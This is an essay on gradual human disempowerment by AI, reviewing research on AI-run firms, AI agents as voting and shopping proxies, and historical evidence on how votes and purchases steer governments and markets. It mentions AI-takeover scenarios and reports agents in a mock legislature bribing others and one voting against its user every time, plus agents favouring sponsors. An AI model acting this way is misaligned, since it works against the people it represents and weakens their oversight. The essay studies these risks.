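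A person could own an AI-run company outright and still have little influence over its goals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal entity called the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and the law would require it to have identifiable human owners so that courts could trace an AI's actions to a person. The proposal fits Davidson's assumption that humans own the wealth. But Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers, which would use its money and computing power to pursue them.

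However, a reader of Davidson's notes objected to the comparison with kings because kings didn't lose power gradually and quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II tried again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted much less power. The American colonies broke away in a war, the French beheaded Louis XVI, and British monarchs then gave up most of their remaining power without a fight. A matching AI story would involve violent takeovers in some countries and peaceful surrender in the rest, which is close to the traditional picture of an AI takeover. The history supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlive the power behind it, but it gives much less support to the idea that powerful people lose control without noticing.

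The same reader thought that persuasion had also played a part. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. The reader suggested that AI might not have that advantage over people, because groups that favour human control could use AI writing too. Even if they paid for only 1% of it, that 1% could be about as entertaining as the rest.

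In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Matthew Barnett asks whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad at all. Few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. But aristocrats kept the same legal rights as the people who overtook them, and AI might not treat humans as well.

### A story in which voters choose it

Davidson also tried to write a convincing version of the story he disputes. In his version, about twenty companies build advanced AI, and several blocs of countries compete. Their AI doesn't seek power, but it diverts some resources to aims that nobody values. People who use it heavily get ahead of their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that excuse the waste, such as that they have no right to judge an AI's goal of making paperclips. Truthful AI advisers become unpopular, and companies stop selling them. Governments can't verify that a rival's AI will keep an agreement,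 because they would first have to inspect the AI they send to inspect it. Nobody is dying, so nobody has an urgent selfish reason to stop. The few people who see the problem keep their savings, perhaps less than 1% of the world's wealth, but they lose the vote on what to do with the rest.

Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks such large changes are unlikely. It requires AI that is bad enough to waste most of the world's resources but not bad enough to seize power, and he doubts that this state could last for years while millions of AI researchers worked on the problem. He also expects fewer people to hold power, which would make it easier for them to agree.

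In this story, officials still count the ballots and obey the results. Elections fail to protect people because voters now want something their earlier selves would have hated.

### People who refuse to go along

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he argues that they include positive feedback, which reinforces a trend, but leave out negative feedback, which slows it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, for example, corporate wealth and favourable laws reinforce each other. Jedlička describes an opposing process in which layoffs make people angry, some of them organise, and unions or voters then restrict the technology they blame.

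Jedlička stresses that people act on their beliefs about a technology, accurate or not. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it is about to. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will soon make people powerless could start a political revolt long before AI is capable of it, and the revolt might stop the prediction from coming true. His "social singularity" is the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

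Jedlička expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to side with its owners, and people who have lost work or freedom to oppose them. The opponents could be hard to ignore, because many of the workers AI displaces are skilled professionals who may organise better than earlier workers did. He also doubts that people in every country would lose influence in the same way, because the European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it.

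Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen a government for decades, and that a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before anyone revolted.

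Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI-assisted security forces to contain it. Jedlička is right that they discuss this only briefly. However, he doesn't show that protesters would defeat such forces or work out when each of his mechanisms would prevail. His critique gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but less reason to expect ordinary people to win.

### The factual questions in dispute

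Davidson and his critics agree that AI could leave most people with little influence. They disagree about whether it must, and about whether the powerful would lose control too. Much of this turns on questions of fact:

- How many people will own enough to live on if wages disappear? Davidson's argument about income protects ordinary shoppers only if ownership is widespread.
- Will governments keep obeying voters whose work and taxes they no longer need? Greenblatt's argument about voting assumes that they will.
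- Will voters and leaders get truthful advice from AI, including on subjects where the truth is unwelcome, and will they act on it?
- Does keeping humans in charge cost a company or country something once, or does it cost something in every round of competition?
- Will AI systems control property and decisions in practice, even if the law gives them no rights?
- Can protesters still force a change when the police and soldiers are machines?
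- Will people notice a loss of control while they can still reverse it? Davidson expects a gradual process to give them time to learn and respond, but they could lose the means of reversing it before the harm is obvious.

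## The case that AI agents could make weak feedback stronger

Davidson and Greenblatt argue that voters and owners can keep the influence they already have. Some economists and political scientists are more hopeful and think AI agents could give ordinary people more. They point out that few people have time to read a city's contracts or compare forty phone tariffs, and fewer know enough to understand them. The American sugar subsidy, for example, wasn't worth a voter's time to investigate. It could be worth ten cents to have an AI agent investigate it, although the voter would still have to care enough about $5.75 a year to act on the answer.

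### Citizens who check

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) describes a good future and a bad one. In the good one, citizens ask an AI agent whether a politician's claim fits the evidence and matches what they said three years ago. Checking this takes time and expertise today. If anyone could do it in seconds, politicians would have a reason to avoid dubious claims, because they would expect to be caught.

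Page cites an experiment with around 3,000 people, in which those who used AI to look into political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. But they gained only about as much as people who used ordinary internet search. People have had search engines for decades, so Page's argument depends on them checking more often once AI makes checking easier.

Software can also monitor politicians without being asked. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose program, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes the results. A similar program might restrain the mayor who steers a contract to a friend because voters can't tell who did what. If it traced the contract to her and voters cared, the threat of losing office could again outweigh her gain from the deal.

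### An agent for every voter

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, published in his newsletter Free Systems in March 2026, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall proposed giving each citizen a "tireless, automated delegate." The delegate would follow what elected representatives do between elections and suggest how the citizen should vote. It would also do work that few people have the patience for, such as monitoring school board meetings and filing public comments on new regulations.

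*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy* published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, presents a bolder version of this idea. Someone who likes one party's plan for buses and another party's plan for taxes can't express both preferences with a single vote. An agent that knew their views could vote for them on hundreds of separate questions and ask them only when it was unsure. The excerpt also cautions that people form their political views partly by arguing with each other, and that they may get worse at it if they leave the arguing to agents.

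Such an agent has to know what its user wants. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could predict this, using data from 267 volunteers who chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models trained on data from half the volunteers predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. All the models were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one.

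These models were small by today's standards, and newer ones may do better. The bigger limitation is that they had no data on past choices by the people whose choices they predicted, so they predicted what similar people would want. An agent built this way could represent a typical young graduate in Rio quite well and still miss whatever made a particular graduate unusual.

Hall tried interviews instead, with a class of thirty Stanford undergraduates. The students voted on ten shareholder proposals, and a week later each trained a personal agent by talking to it. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, also on Free Systems, he reports that the agents matched their students' votes only 62% of the time, though they ran on a small, cheap model. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their students had demanded the agent's hardest questions, and the other had told it to argue with him.

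Many students found they didn't know what they thought. This raises an old question about whether human representatives should be delegates, who do what their constituents would do themselves, or trustees, who follow their own judgment of what is best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies this question to AI. A trustee agent might serve an undecided voter well, but its vote would reflect the agent's own conclusions, making it a much weaker check on the government if the agent is wrong.

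Hall next put the students' agents in a mock legislature, where they could buy and sell votes with tokens. Many agents bribed others that already agreed with them, and one voted against its student's wishes on every proposal. In Hall's earlier experiment, a group of agents expanded their own constitution from under 200 words to almost 10,000 and spent nearly all their debating time on procedure.

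### Deliberation without a meeting

Voting on more questions doesn't help people work out a compromise. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a system for that purpose, the Habermas Machine, which they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works. Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16:

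1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes in an election.
4. The group sees the leading drafts, ranks them, and criticises the winner.
5. The system writes new drafts in response, and the group votes again.

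The process takes about 15 minutes per question. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended less divided than they began. The first drafts of the statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised drafts gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share.

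The experiments used groups of five or fewer, and Tessler and colleagues warn that a large group might get a bland statement that says little. They suggest building up agreement in stages, though nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. A thousand residents could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

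People still have to read and write at every stage, so their attention remains the bottleneck. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, tried to remove this bottleneck with a public website where AI agents deliberate for users who are away. Opinions that agents wrote from information they already had about their users were more alike than opinions based on a fresh interview (0.745 against 0.649 on a common measure of text similarity). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users can correct anything their agent writes, but only 8 of 91 had ever corrected an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but given how alike the opinions were, it is more likely that most never read what their agent wrote.

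*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from 746 Americans who helped to divide a budget for AI safety. Each person tried three methods and rated their satisfaction out of 10: joining a discussion with AI agents (7.6), sending an agent to speak for them (6.9), and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone (6.1). On a longer questionnaire, sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But people can be satisfied with a representative who gets them very little, and some participants felt that their agents had got them very little, including one whose agent got "steamrolled".

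### Buyers who notice

The argument for markets is simpler, because a shopper's agent doesn't have to reach agreement with anyone else's. In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating and checking that the other side keeps its word, explain much of how businesses organise themselves. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI agents nearly eliminated these costs.

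An agent could compare every phone contract on sale and pick one that suits how much its user actually calls, which would hurt companies that profit from customers' bad guesses about their own usage. It could also bargain without getting tired or impatient. A family might give up after calling three holiday landlords, but its agent could negotiate with fifty, starting a year and a half before the trip. Shahidi and colleagues expect producers to learn more clearly what people want, and to earn more by making it than by making things that sell because of advertising.

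Agents could make cutting quality unprofitable for the firm with 1,200 buyers in the earlier example. Switching to worse materials raised its earnings per buyer from 10 to 12, and the switch was profitable because only half the buyers noticed and only a quarter of those found a replacement. If every buyer had an agent that checked materials and read reviews, so that 90% noticed, 270 buyers would leave even if replacements were no easier to find. Total earnings would then fall from 12,000 to 11,160. The switch becomes unprofitable once more than two thirds of buyers notice.

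Many economists expected the internet to make sellers of the same product charge nearly the same price, because shoppers could easily compare prices, but this mostly didn't happen. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they were still reluctant to spend it searching. Agents would remove that obstacle, but they may also match people so closely to particular products that nothing else seems like a good substitute, and sellers could then charge more.

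### Loyalty, access and room for more input

Page says his good scenario requires that agents serve each individual's interests and that AI companies have little central influence over what those agents say. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring with them from one that a shopping site lends them. The borrowed agent is convenient and knows the site well, but the site can use it to push its own products. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that someone whose agent finds a good price can't see whether it was the best price or whether the agent favoured a sponsor.

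People who bring their own agents still depend on AI companies, since nearly everyone's agent runs on some company's model. Hall asks what would happen if a user told an agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. Agents can also work against their users' interests by accident. When Hall had AI recommend votes on shareholder proposals, he could easily reverse its advice by changing a few words in a proposal.

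Careful shoppers protect careless ones, which may make unequal access to agents less worrying, but only if the firm has to treat all buyers alike. Suppose some of the firm's 1,200 buyers have agents, and half of the rest still notice the cut. Once more than 500 buyers have agents, cutting quality for everyone loses money, so people without agents benefit too. But if the firm can tell who has an agent, it can keep the good materials for 500 buyers and sell the worse version to the other 700. It would lose about 88 of those 700 and still earn 350 more than before.

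In politics, the quality of the agent could matter as much as having one. Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 discussions about a budget between agents representing simulated people. Agents pulled the final budget closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages or were told to be less cooperative. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Citizens with equal votes could therefore have unequal influence if some paid for better agents.

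Institutions would also have to cope with far more input. *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, a January 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent but could weaken the public debate that makes their results legitimate. Employers already face a version of this problem, because applicants can use AI to send customised letters at almost no cost, which makes it hard to pick out the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect some websites to respond by charging people to post. If a government charged for comments, it would mostly lose those from poor people.

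### Sellers, parties and governments have agents too

The main objection is that everyone else can use the same tools. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* recounts that nearly a decade ago, a 19-year-old student used software to submit millions of comments supporting an American regulation, and its opponents were using software too. Congressional staff now use AI to handle constituents' letters, and campaigns use it to find voters and raise money. If AI both writes and answers the letters, constituents and politicians will exchange more messages, but politicians may learn no more about what people want.

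Sellers can respond by making products harder to compare. Suppose the firm with 1,200 buyers disguised its cheaper materials well enough that only 60% of buyers noticed, even with agents helping them. Then 180 would leave and the firm would earn 12,240, so the cut would again be profitable if the disguise cost less than 240. Parties could similarly tailor messages to mislead voters' agents or to persuade the voters directly.

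Page's bad scenario is about government surveillance. Towards the end of the East German regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants watching about 16 million people, or roughly one for every sixty people. AI could let a government assign every citizen an agent that reads what they write and looks for early signs of disloyalty. The state would save most of the wages and would no longer have to worry about its informants' loyalty.

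Supporters of personal agents reply that competition limits how far companies can turn agents against their users. Gudiño-Rosero notes that people can choose among hundreds of language models, and that being able to switch reduces the risk of manipulation. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument, in which someone who consults several AI agents with somewhat wrong goals can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned agent, provided a weighted average of the agents' goals is close to the user's own. Suppose a shopper cares equally about price and durability. One agent gives price 80% of the weight and durability 20%, and a competing agent reverses those weights. The average of their goals matches the shopper's, and competing for the shopper's business can push both agents towards useful advice. But if every agent also gives some weight to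 its maker's commission, any weighted average of their goals will too.

The reply therefore works only if agents differ in the right ways, and some evidence suggests they may be too similar. Habermolt users could also connect agents they ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, but Low and colleagues found that those agents' opinions were just as alike as those of the site's own agents. Competition also requires that people can switch. Shahidi and colleagues expect some platforms to shut out agents they don't control, and note that a few firms may dominate the underlying models.

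Competition is a better answer to dishonest sellers than to Page's surveillance state, because shoppers can replace a bad shopping agent but citizens can't replace an agent that the government assigns to watch them. They would have to organise and vote, under that agent's surveillance, to elect a government that promised to remove it.

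## How well votes and purchases steer without AI

AI can only take away influence that people already have, so if elections and shopping never changed much, gradual disempowerment would be a smaller loss than either side of the debate supposes. The clearest evidence on elections comes from cases where a group's votes suddenly began to count while little else about the group changed.

### When more people's votes counted

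Before the Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote nationwide in 1920, 29 of the 48 states had already granted them at least partial voting rights, at different times. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used these differences in timing to study what women's votes changed. Soon after a state's suffrage law passed, legislators began voting differently and local spending on public health jumped. Much of the money went to door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide, and the decline was limited to infectious diseases that hygiene helps prevent.

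In an earlier draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), Miller found no unusual change in child mortality just before the suffrage laws passed, which suggests that the states adopting them weren't already becoming healthier. The effects were also similar in states that chose women's suffrage and in states where the Nineteenth Amendment imposed it. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) estimate that Black children who grew up entirely under women's suffrage got about an extra year of schooling, on top of a previous average of 5.2 years. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues found that when the first antibiotics arrived in 1937, deaths in childbirth fell further in states where women had been voting for longer.

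Politicians responded to women's suffrage before anyone knew how women would vote. In 1921, Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the federal Children's Bureau over a million dollars a year. A historian whom Miller quotes attributes the law mainly to fear that women would vote as a bloc.

Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. This was hard for the 23% of adults who couldn't read or write a simple note. Voters also faced long lists of candidates. In São Paulo in 1998, 1,265 people ran for the state legislature alone. Officials threw out huge numbers of blank and spoiled ballots. The government then introduced a machine with a telephone-style keypad that showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a wrong number. The government mainly wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply.

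In 1998, Brazil didn't have enough electronic voting machines for every municipality, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compares municipalities just above and below that cutoff. The machines reduced wasted votes by an amount equal to more than 10% of turnout, and the effect was largest where more people were illiterate. Left-wing parties also gained.

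To find out whether policy changed too, Fujiwara compared whole states. Voters above the line switched to machines in 1998 and the rest switched in 2002, so a state with 80% of its voters above the line would make most of the change in 1998, and a state with 30% would make most of it in 2002. If the machines raised health spending, the first state should pull ahead after 1998 and the second should catch up after 2002. Fujiwara found this pattern, and it is hard to think of another cause that would follow the same schedule.

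In effect, the machines gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate. Fujiwara estimates that this raised state health spending by 34% over eight years. The share of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies born underweight fell by half a percentage point. There was no such change for babies of better-educated mothers, who relied less on public clinics. *Free or fair elections?*, a later study of the same machines, finds that they also stopped officials from adding fake votes during the count, so some of the effect may have come from more honest counting.

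Policy changed after the votes of American women and illiterate Brazilians started to count, even though their governments depended on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers about as much as before. Votes must therefore have some effect on their own. But both governments still needed their people, so neither case shows how much votes would help people whom nobody needed.

### The public as a thermostat

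Voters also have to notice what a government does between elections. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, tested whether they do. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room is warm enough. If the public works in the same way, then

demand for more spending = the spending people want − the spending they have

so a rise in the defence budget should leave fewer people asking for more defence.

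Surveys had asked Americans for years whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and other areas. Wlezien subtracted the percentage who answered "too much" from the percentage who answered "too little", and compared this net support for more spending with budgets from 1977 to 1991. When Congress raised defence appropriations by 1% after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points, after allowing for changes in how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union.

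The thermostat works much less well for social spending. A 10% rise in total spending on cities, education, the environment, health and welfare lowered net support by less than 2 points. People mostly reacted to the total rather than to each programme's budget, though welfare was a partial exception. Wlezien suspects people hear that a president has cut "social programs" but rarely learn which ones. A government could then cut health spending and raise education spending by the same amount without many people changing what they ask for.

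Even the defence result is more than one might expect from a public that knows little about politics. Stuart Soroka, who has worked with Wlezien on the subject, calls this a mystery in the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*. But Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the pattern fits issues on which the parties disagree, and that where a society's values are shifting, opinion keeps moving in one direction for a long time.

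### Whose wishes policy follows

Wlezien measured how the public reacts to policy. Those reactions steer government only if policy changes in response, and his measurements leave open whether it does.

In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to American policy. They checked whether the government made each change within four years, then tested how well three things predicted the outcome: the views of middle-income people, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of interest groups. Middle-income support alone predicted fairly well which changes would happen, but its effect almost disappeared once Gilens and Page accounted for the other two. Bashir (2015), who criticises the study, quotes their conclusion that average citizens have "little or no independent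 influence". A change that 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time.

The word "independent" matters because rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same questions in 2017 and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

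Peter Enns argued in 2015 that two groups may rank policies in the same order even when they support each policy to different degrees. Suppose 80% of the rich and 65% of middle-income people want a new motorway, while 40% of the rich and 25% of middle-income people want a new opera house. A government that listened only to the rich would build the motorway first, which is also what middle-income people want. Enns calls this coincidental representation.

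These replies make a good case that middle-income Americans often get what they want. They don't show that the government would still give it to them if the rich wanted something else. The middle's 47% success rate on 185 questions is some evidence that it might, but even on many of those questions, the rich and the middle weren't very far apart. This overlap may matter more with AI. If most people live on wages or state payments while a few live on the profits of AI companies, the two groups could disagree much more often than the rich and the middle did between 1981 and 2002.

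### Rewarding the cure

A government that follows its voters closely can still serve them badly if the voters reward the wrong things. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results in over 3,000 American counties between 1988 and 2004 with federal disaster spending in those counties. It separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers after a flood, from spending on preparedness, such as building flood defences.

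Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. They detected no gain in votes from spending on disaster preparedness.

An extra $6.7 million of spending on disaster preparedness prevented an estimated $49 million of damage during a four-year election cycle, or a little over $7 for each dollar spent. Including later years, the estimate rises to about $15 per dollar. These are averages, and the next dollar might save less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. But the government was far from a sensible balance between relief and preparedness. It spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, and the gap was much wider in 2004 than in 1988.

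Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward presidents for preparedness even when the projects began and ended within one presidential term. They checked this in case presidents get no credit because the flood comes after they leave office. They also found that relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that this research has given voters an unfair reputation for favoring disaster relief over prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. When asked which the government should put first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government also chose prevention, and hearing arguments for relief barely narrowed the gap. Respondents also preferred imaginary governors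 who had spent money on prevention. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed as often as other measures.

Voters like prevention but don't reward it, and Gilens and colleagues suggest that this is because voters seldom hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, whereas a politician who reinforces a levee may not publicise the work, especially since state legislators wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a separate study from the same year that also attributes opposition to preparedness to missing information, rather than to a lack of first-hand experience of disasters.

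Both findings can be true, because the survey told people what an imaginary governor had done, while voters in a real election would have to find out for themselves. An AI agent that told them about levees might therefore help a lot. But lack of publicity probably isn't the whole explanation, since people can see a crew clearing debris from their street, and that won no votes either. If voters mainly reward governments for payments made to them personally, better information will help less.

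### Blame for bad luck

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have a more worrying theory, which they call blind retrospection, that voters punish whoever is in office when life gets worse, whether or not that person had anything to do with it. Their most famous example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916. Tourists fled, leaving three quarters of the shore's resort rooms empty at the height of the season. That November, President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote fell by about 3 percentage points in the four affected counties compared with the rest of the state.

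*Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (Fowler and Hall, 2017) examined every fatal shark attack in American history alongside county election results from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect on elections. It also compared coastal and inland counties in states and years without shark attacks. The difference in vote swing was statistically significant in 27% of these comparisons, although only about 5% should be significant by chance. According to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*, this means that a result as large as the one from 1916 would occur about 32% of the time even if sharks had no effect, not 1% of the time as Achen and Bartels had reported.

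Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, reply that they never expected most shark attacks to matter, but that the attacks of 1916 ruined a whole tourist season and people explicitly blamed Wilson for failing to deal with them. That is a fair answer to the search through 140 years of shark attacks, but their answer to the other test is weaker. They point out that coastal counties often differ politically from inland ones, as in Texas and New York. But if coasts often swing differently for ordinary political reasons, one such swing in 1916 is poor evidence that sharks caused it. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) takes up the case again.

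Achen and Bartels have better evidence than shark attacks that voters punish incumbents for events they can't control. They studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters punished the incumbent party for them most of the time, though by very different amounts in different years. However, Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party lost no detectable votes because of disaster damage once they accounted for relief.

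Even if voters do punish incumbents after disasters, that wouldn't prove they are foolish. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that events outside politicians' control can change what voters are able to learn about them. Suppose voters think their mayor is 60% likely to be competent, against 50% for an unknown challenger. In a dry year they learn nothing and re-elect her. A flood shows whether she maintained the levees, which competent mayors do and incompetent ones don't. Across many such cities, 40% of mayors would lose after a flood and none would lose in a dry year. It would look as if voters were punishing mayors for bad luck, although they had removed only the incompetent ones.

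So the case that voters blame politicians for things they didn't control is weaker than its reputation. But the threat of losing office still influences politicians less when voters are unsure whether luck or policy caused their troubles.

### Where shoppers' wants come from

Even well-informed purchases may steer markets poorly if producers shape what buyers want. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create, mostly through advertising, many of the wants they then satisfy. He called this the dependence effect. If a cereal company persuades children to want a sweeter cereal and then sells it to them, the sales mainly show that its advertisements worked.

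Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion didn't follow. People are born wanting little beyond food, shelter and sex, and they learn almost everything else from those around them. Writers helped to create the taste for novels, for example, but it would be odd to call literature worthless for that reason. Hayek accepted that producers try to influence what people want. But each producer competes with many other influences, and none can decide what people will want.

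Hayek is right that learned wants matter. But how well purchases steer markets depends on how far sellers can push demand where they like, which is an empirical question. In a 2021 study, Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman measured the effect of television advertising on sales of 288 consumer brands. Doubling a typical brand's advertising would raise its sales by only about 1%. This supports Hayek on the choice between brands of shampoo, but it tells us less about whether decades of advertising, taken together, have taught people to want more shampoo, or bigger cars, than they otherwise would.

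### Paying for principles

Shoppers who want to influence how companies behave also have to buy according to their principles, and most don't. In a 2000 report for Britain's Co-operative Bank, Roger Cowe and Simon Williams noted that around 30% of shoppers said they cared about companies' ethics, but ethical products rarely got more than 3% of their markets.

Some of those shoppers were probably just being polite to the interviewer. But a field experiment by Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira, published in 2015, shows that the concern does affect what some people buy. In 26 stores of an American grocery chain, they put a Fair Trade label on the two most popular bulk coffees in some weeks and a plain label in others. The Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10%. When they then raised the price of the labelled coffee, buyers of the more expensive one hardly reacted to an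 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by about 30% after a 9% increase. Many people will choose the ethical product if it is labelled and costs nothing extra, but far fewer will pay more for it.

A gap like that can leave a company with no reason to change. In the earlier example, cutting costs reduced the earnings of a firm with 1,200 buyers only if more than one buyer in six left. Suppose the same saving came from dumping waste in a river. If 30% of buyers acted on their principles and left, the firm would earn less than before. If only 3% did, it would lose 36 customers, but its earnings would still rise from 12,000 to 13,968.

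### Two boycotts

Boycott organisers try to close the gap by getting many customers to leave at once. In July 2020, the chief executive of Goya, a Latin American food company, praised Donald Trump at the White House. Calls for a boycott spread quickly, and Trump's supporters responded by urging people to buy more Goya. The marketing researchers Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu tracked what households bought. Most social media posts favoured the boycott, but Goya's sales rose by 22%. Much of the increase came from strongly Republican counties, and there was no matching fall in strongly Democratic ones. The increase had vanished within three weeks.

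Bud Light did much worse. In April 2023, the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted the beer in a short video, and conservatives called for a boycott. The same three researchers found that over the next three months, Bud Light's sales were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years. Modelo Especial soon replaced it as America's best-selling beer. Bud Light's owner, Anheuser-Busch InBev, reported that its American revenue fell by 10.5% in the second quarter of the year and 13.5% in the third.

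The simplest explanation for why the Bud Light boycott lasted and the Goya boycott didn't is that Bud Light has close substitutes. Its drinkers could pick up Coors Light or Miller Lite from the same fridge for about the same price, and many would hardly have noticed the difference in taste. Goya's regular customers included many Latino households who were loyal to the brand and would have found it harder to replace. The boycotters also mattered more to Bud Light, because many of its drinkers were conservatives, whereas many of the people denouncing Goya may never have bought its beans. Choosing Bud Light was also more visible, since people often drink beer in front of friends but keep beans in a cupboard at home.

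Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, but they fit Hirschman's account of exit, in which a firm suffers only if enough of its own customers can easily go elsewhere. The Goya case also shows that social media posts are a poor guide to sales, because the boycott's publicity suggested that sales would fall and they rose.

### The harms that get corrected

Votes and purchases can move large sums of money within months or a few years when people can see a problem, know who is responsible and have an alternative. The successes share these conditions. Poor Brazilians knew whether they could see a doctor, the state governments they elected paid for much of the care, and left-wing parties were offering more of it. Bud Light's drinkers had all seen or heard about the same video, knew who made the beer and could easily buy another.

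The results get much worse when any of these conditions is missing. A levee that holds doesn't make the news, few people can follow the budget of a single social programme, and shoppers can't tell from a product how much its factory pollutes. For problems like these, people already rely less on their own votes and purchases than on officials who happen to care, so AI would be weakening an influence that was already weak.

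This makes it less likely that voters will stop gradual disempowerment in time. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no obvious culprit, and preventing it would require action before most of the harm occurs. In the last century, elections were far better at steering governments on bans, clinics and relief cheques than on problems of that kind.

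## Does the vote keep its force when a state does not need its citizens?

American women and poor Brazilians changed policy once their votes counted, but their governments also needed their work and taxes. Duvenaud suspects that votes get most of their force from such needs. To test that, it helps to ask separately whether people needed economic or military leverage to win the vote and whether they still need it to keep the vote, because the first could be true without the second.

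### How people won the vote

In 1800, small, rich minorities governed most of Europe. Over the next 120 years, they gave the vote to people who could use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that these elites did so mainly because they feared revolution. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," the British prime minister, Earl Grey, said in 1831, after two decades of riots. After his Reform Act, only 813,000 of Britain's roughly 24 million people could vote. In 1866, an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park helped push Parliament towards a second act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Swedish conservatives resisted wider suffrage until 1918, when workers were protesting at home and revolution had broken out in Russia and Germany.

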